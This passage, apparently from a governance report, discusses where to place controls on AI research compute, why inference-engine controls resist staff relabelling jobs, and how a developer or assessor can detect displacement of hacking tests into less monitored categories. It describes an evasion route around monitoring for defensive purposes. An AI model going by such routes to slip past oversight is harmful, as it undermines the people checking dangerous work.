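These movements are a reason to choose carefully where to enforce. A control at the inference engines covers every research job that uses them, so a researcher cannot avoid it by relabelling a job. The European Commission's powers depend more on whether a company sells its model in Europe than on where it has its offices. Moving also has drawbacks. A researcher who leaves the monitored system may lose access to the best models and most of the computing power, and a developer that keeps a model internal gives up the revenue from selling it.

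When a developer tightens a rule for one category of work, it can check for displacement, where staff move that work into a less strictly monitored category. Suppose it starts to require strong monitoring for hacking tests, and the number of registered hacking tests falls by 40% in a month. If the number of jobs labelled "software evaluation" rises by about the same number, staff have probably relabelled their work. If no other category grows and total computing use falls, researchers may be running fewer dangerous tests. An outside assessor could make the same comparison if the developer shared its records for every category, including those it considers safe.
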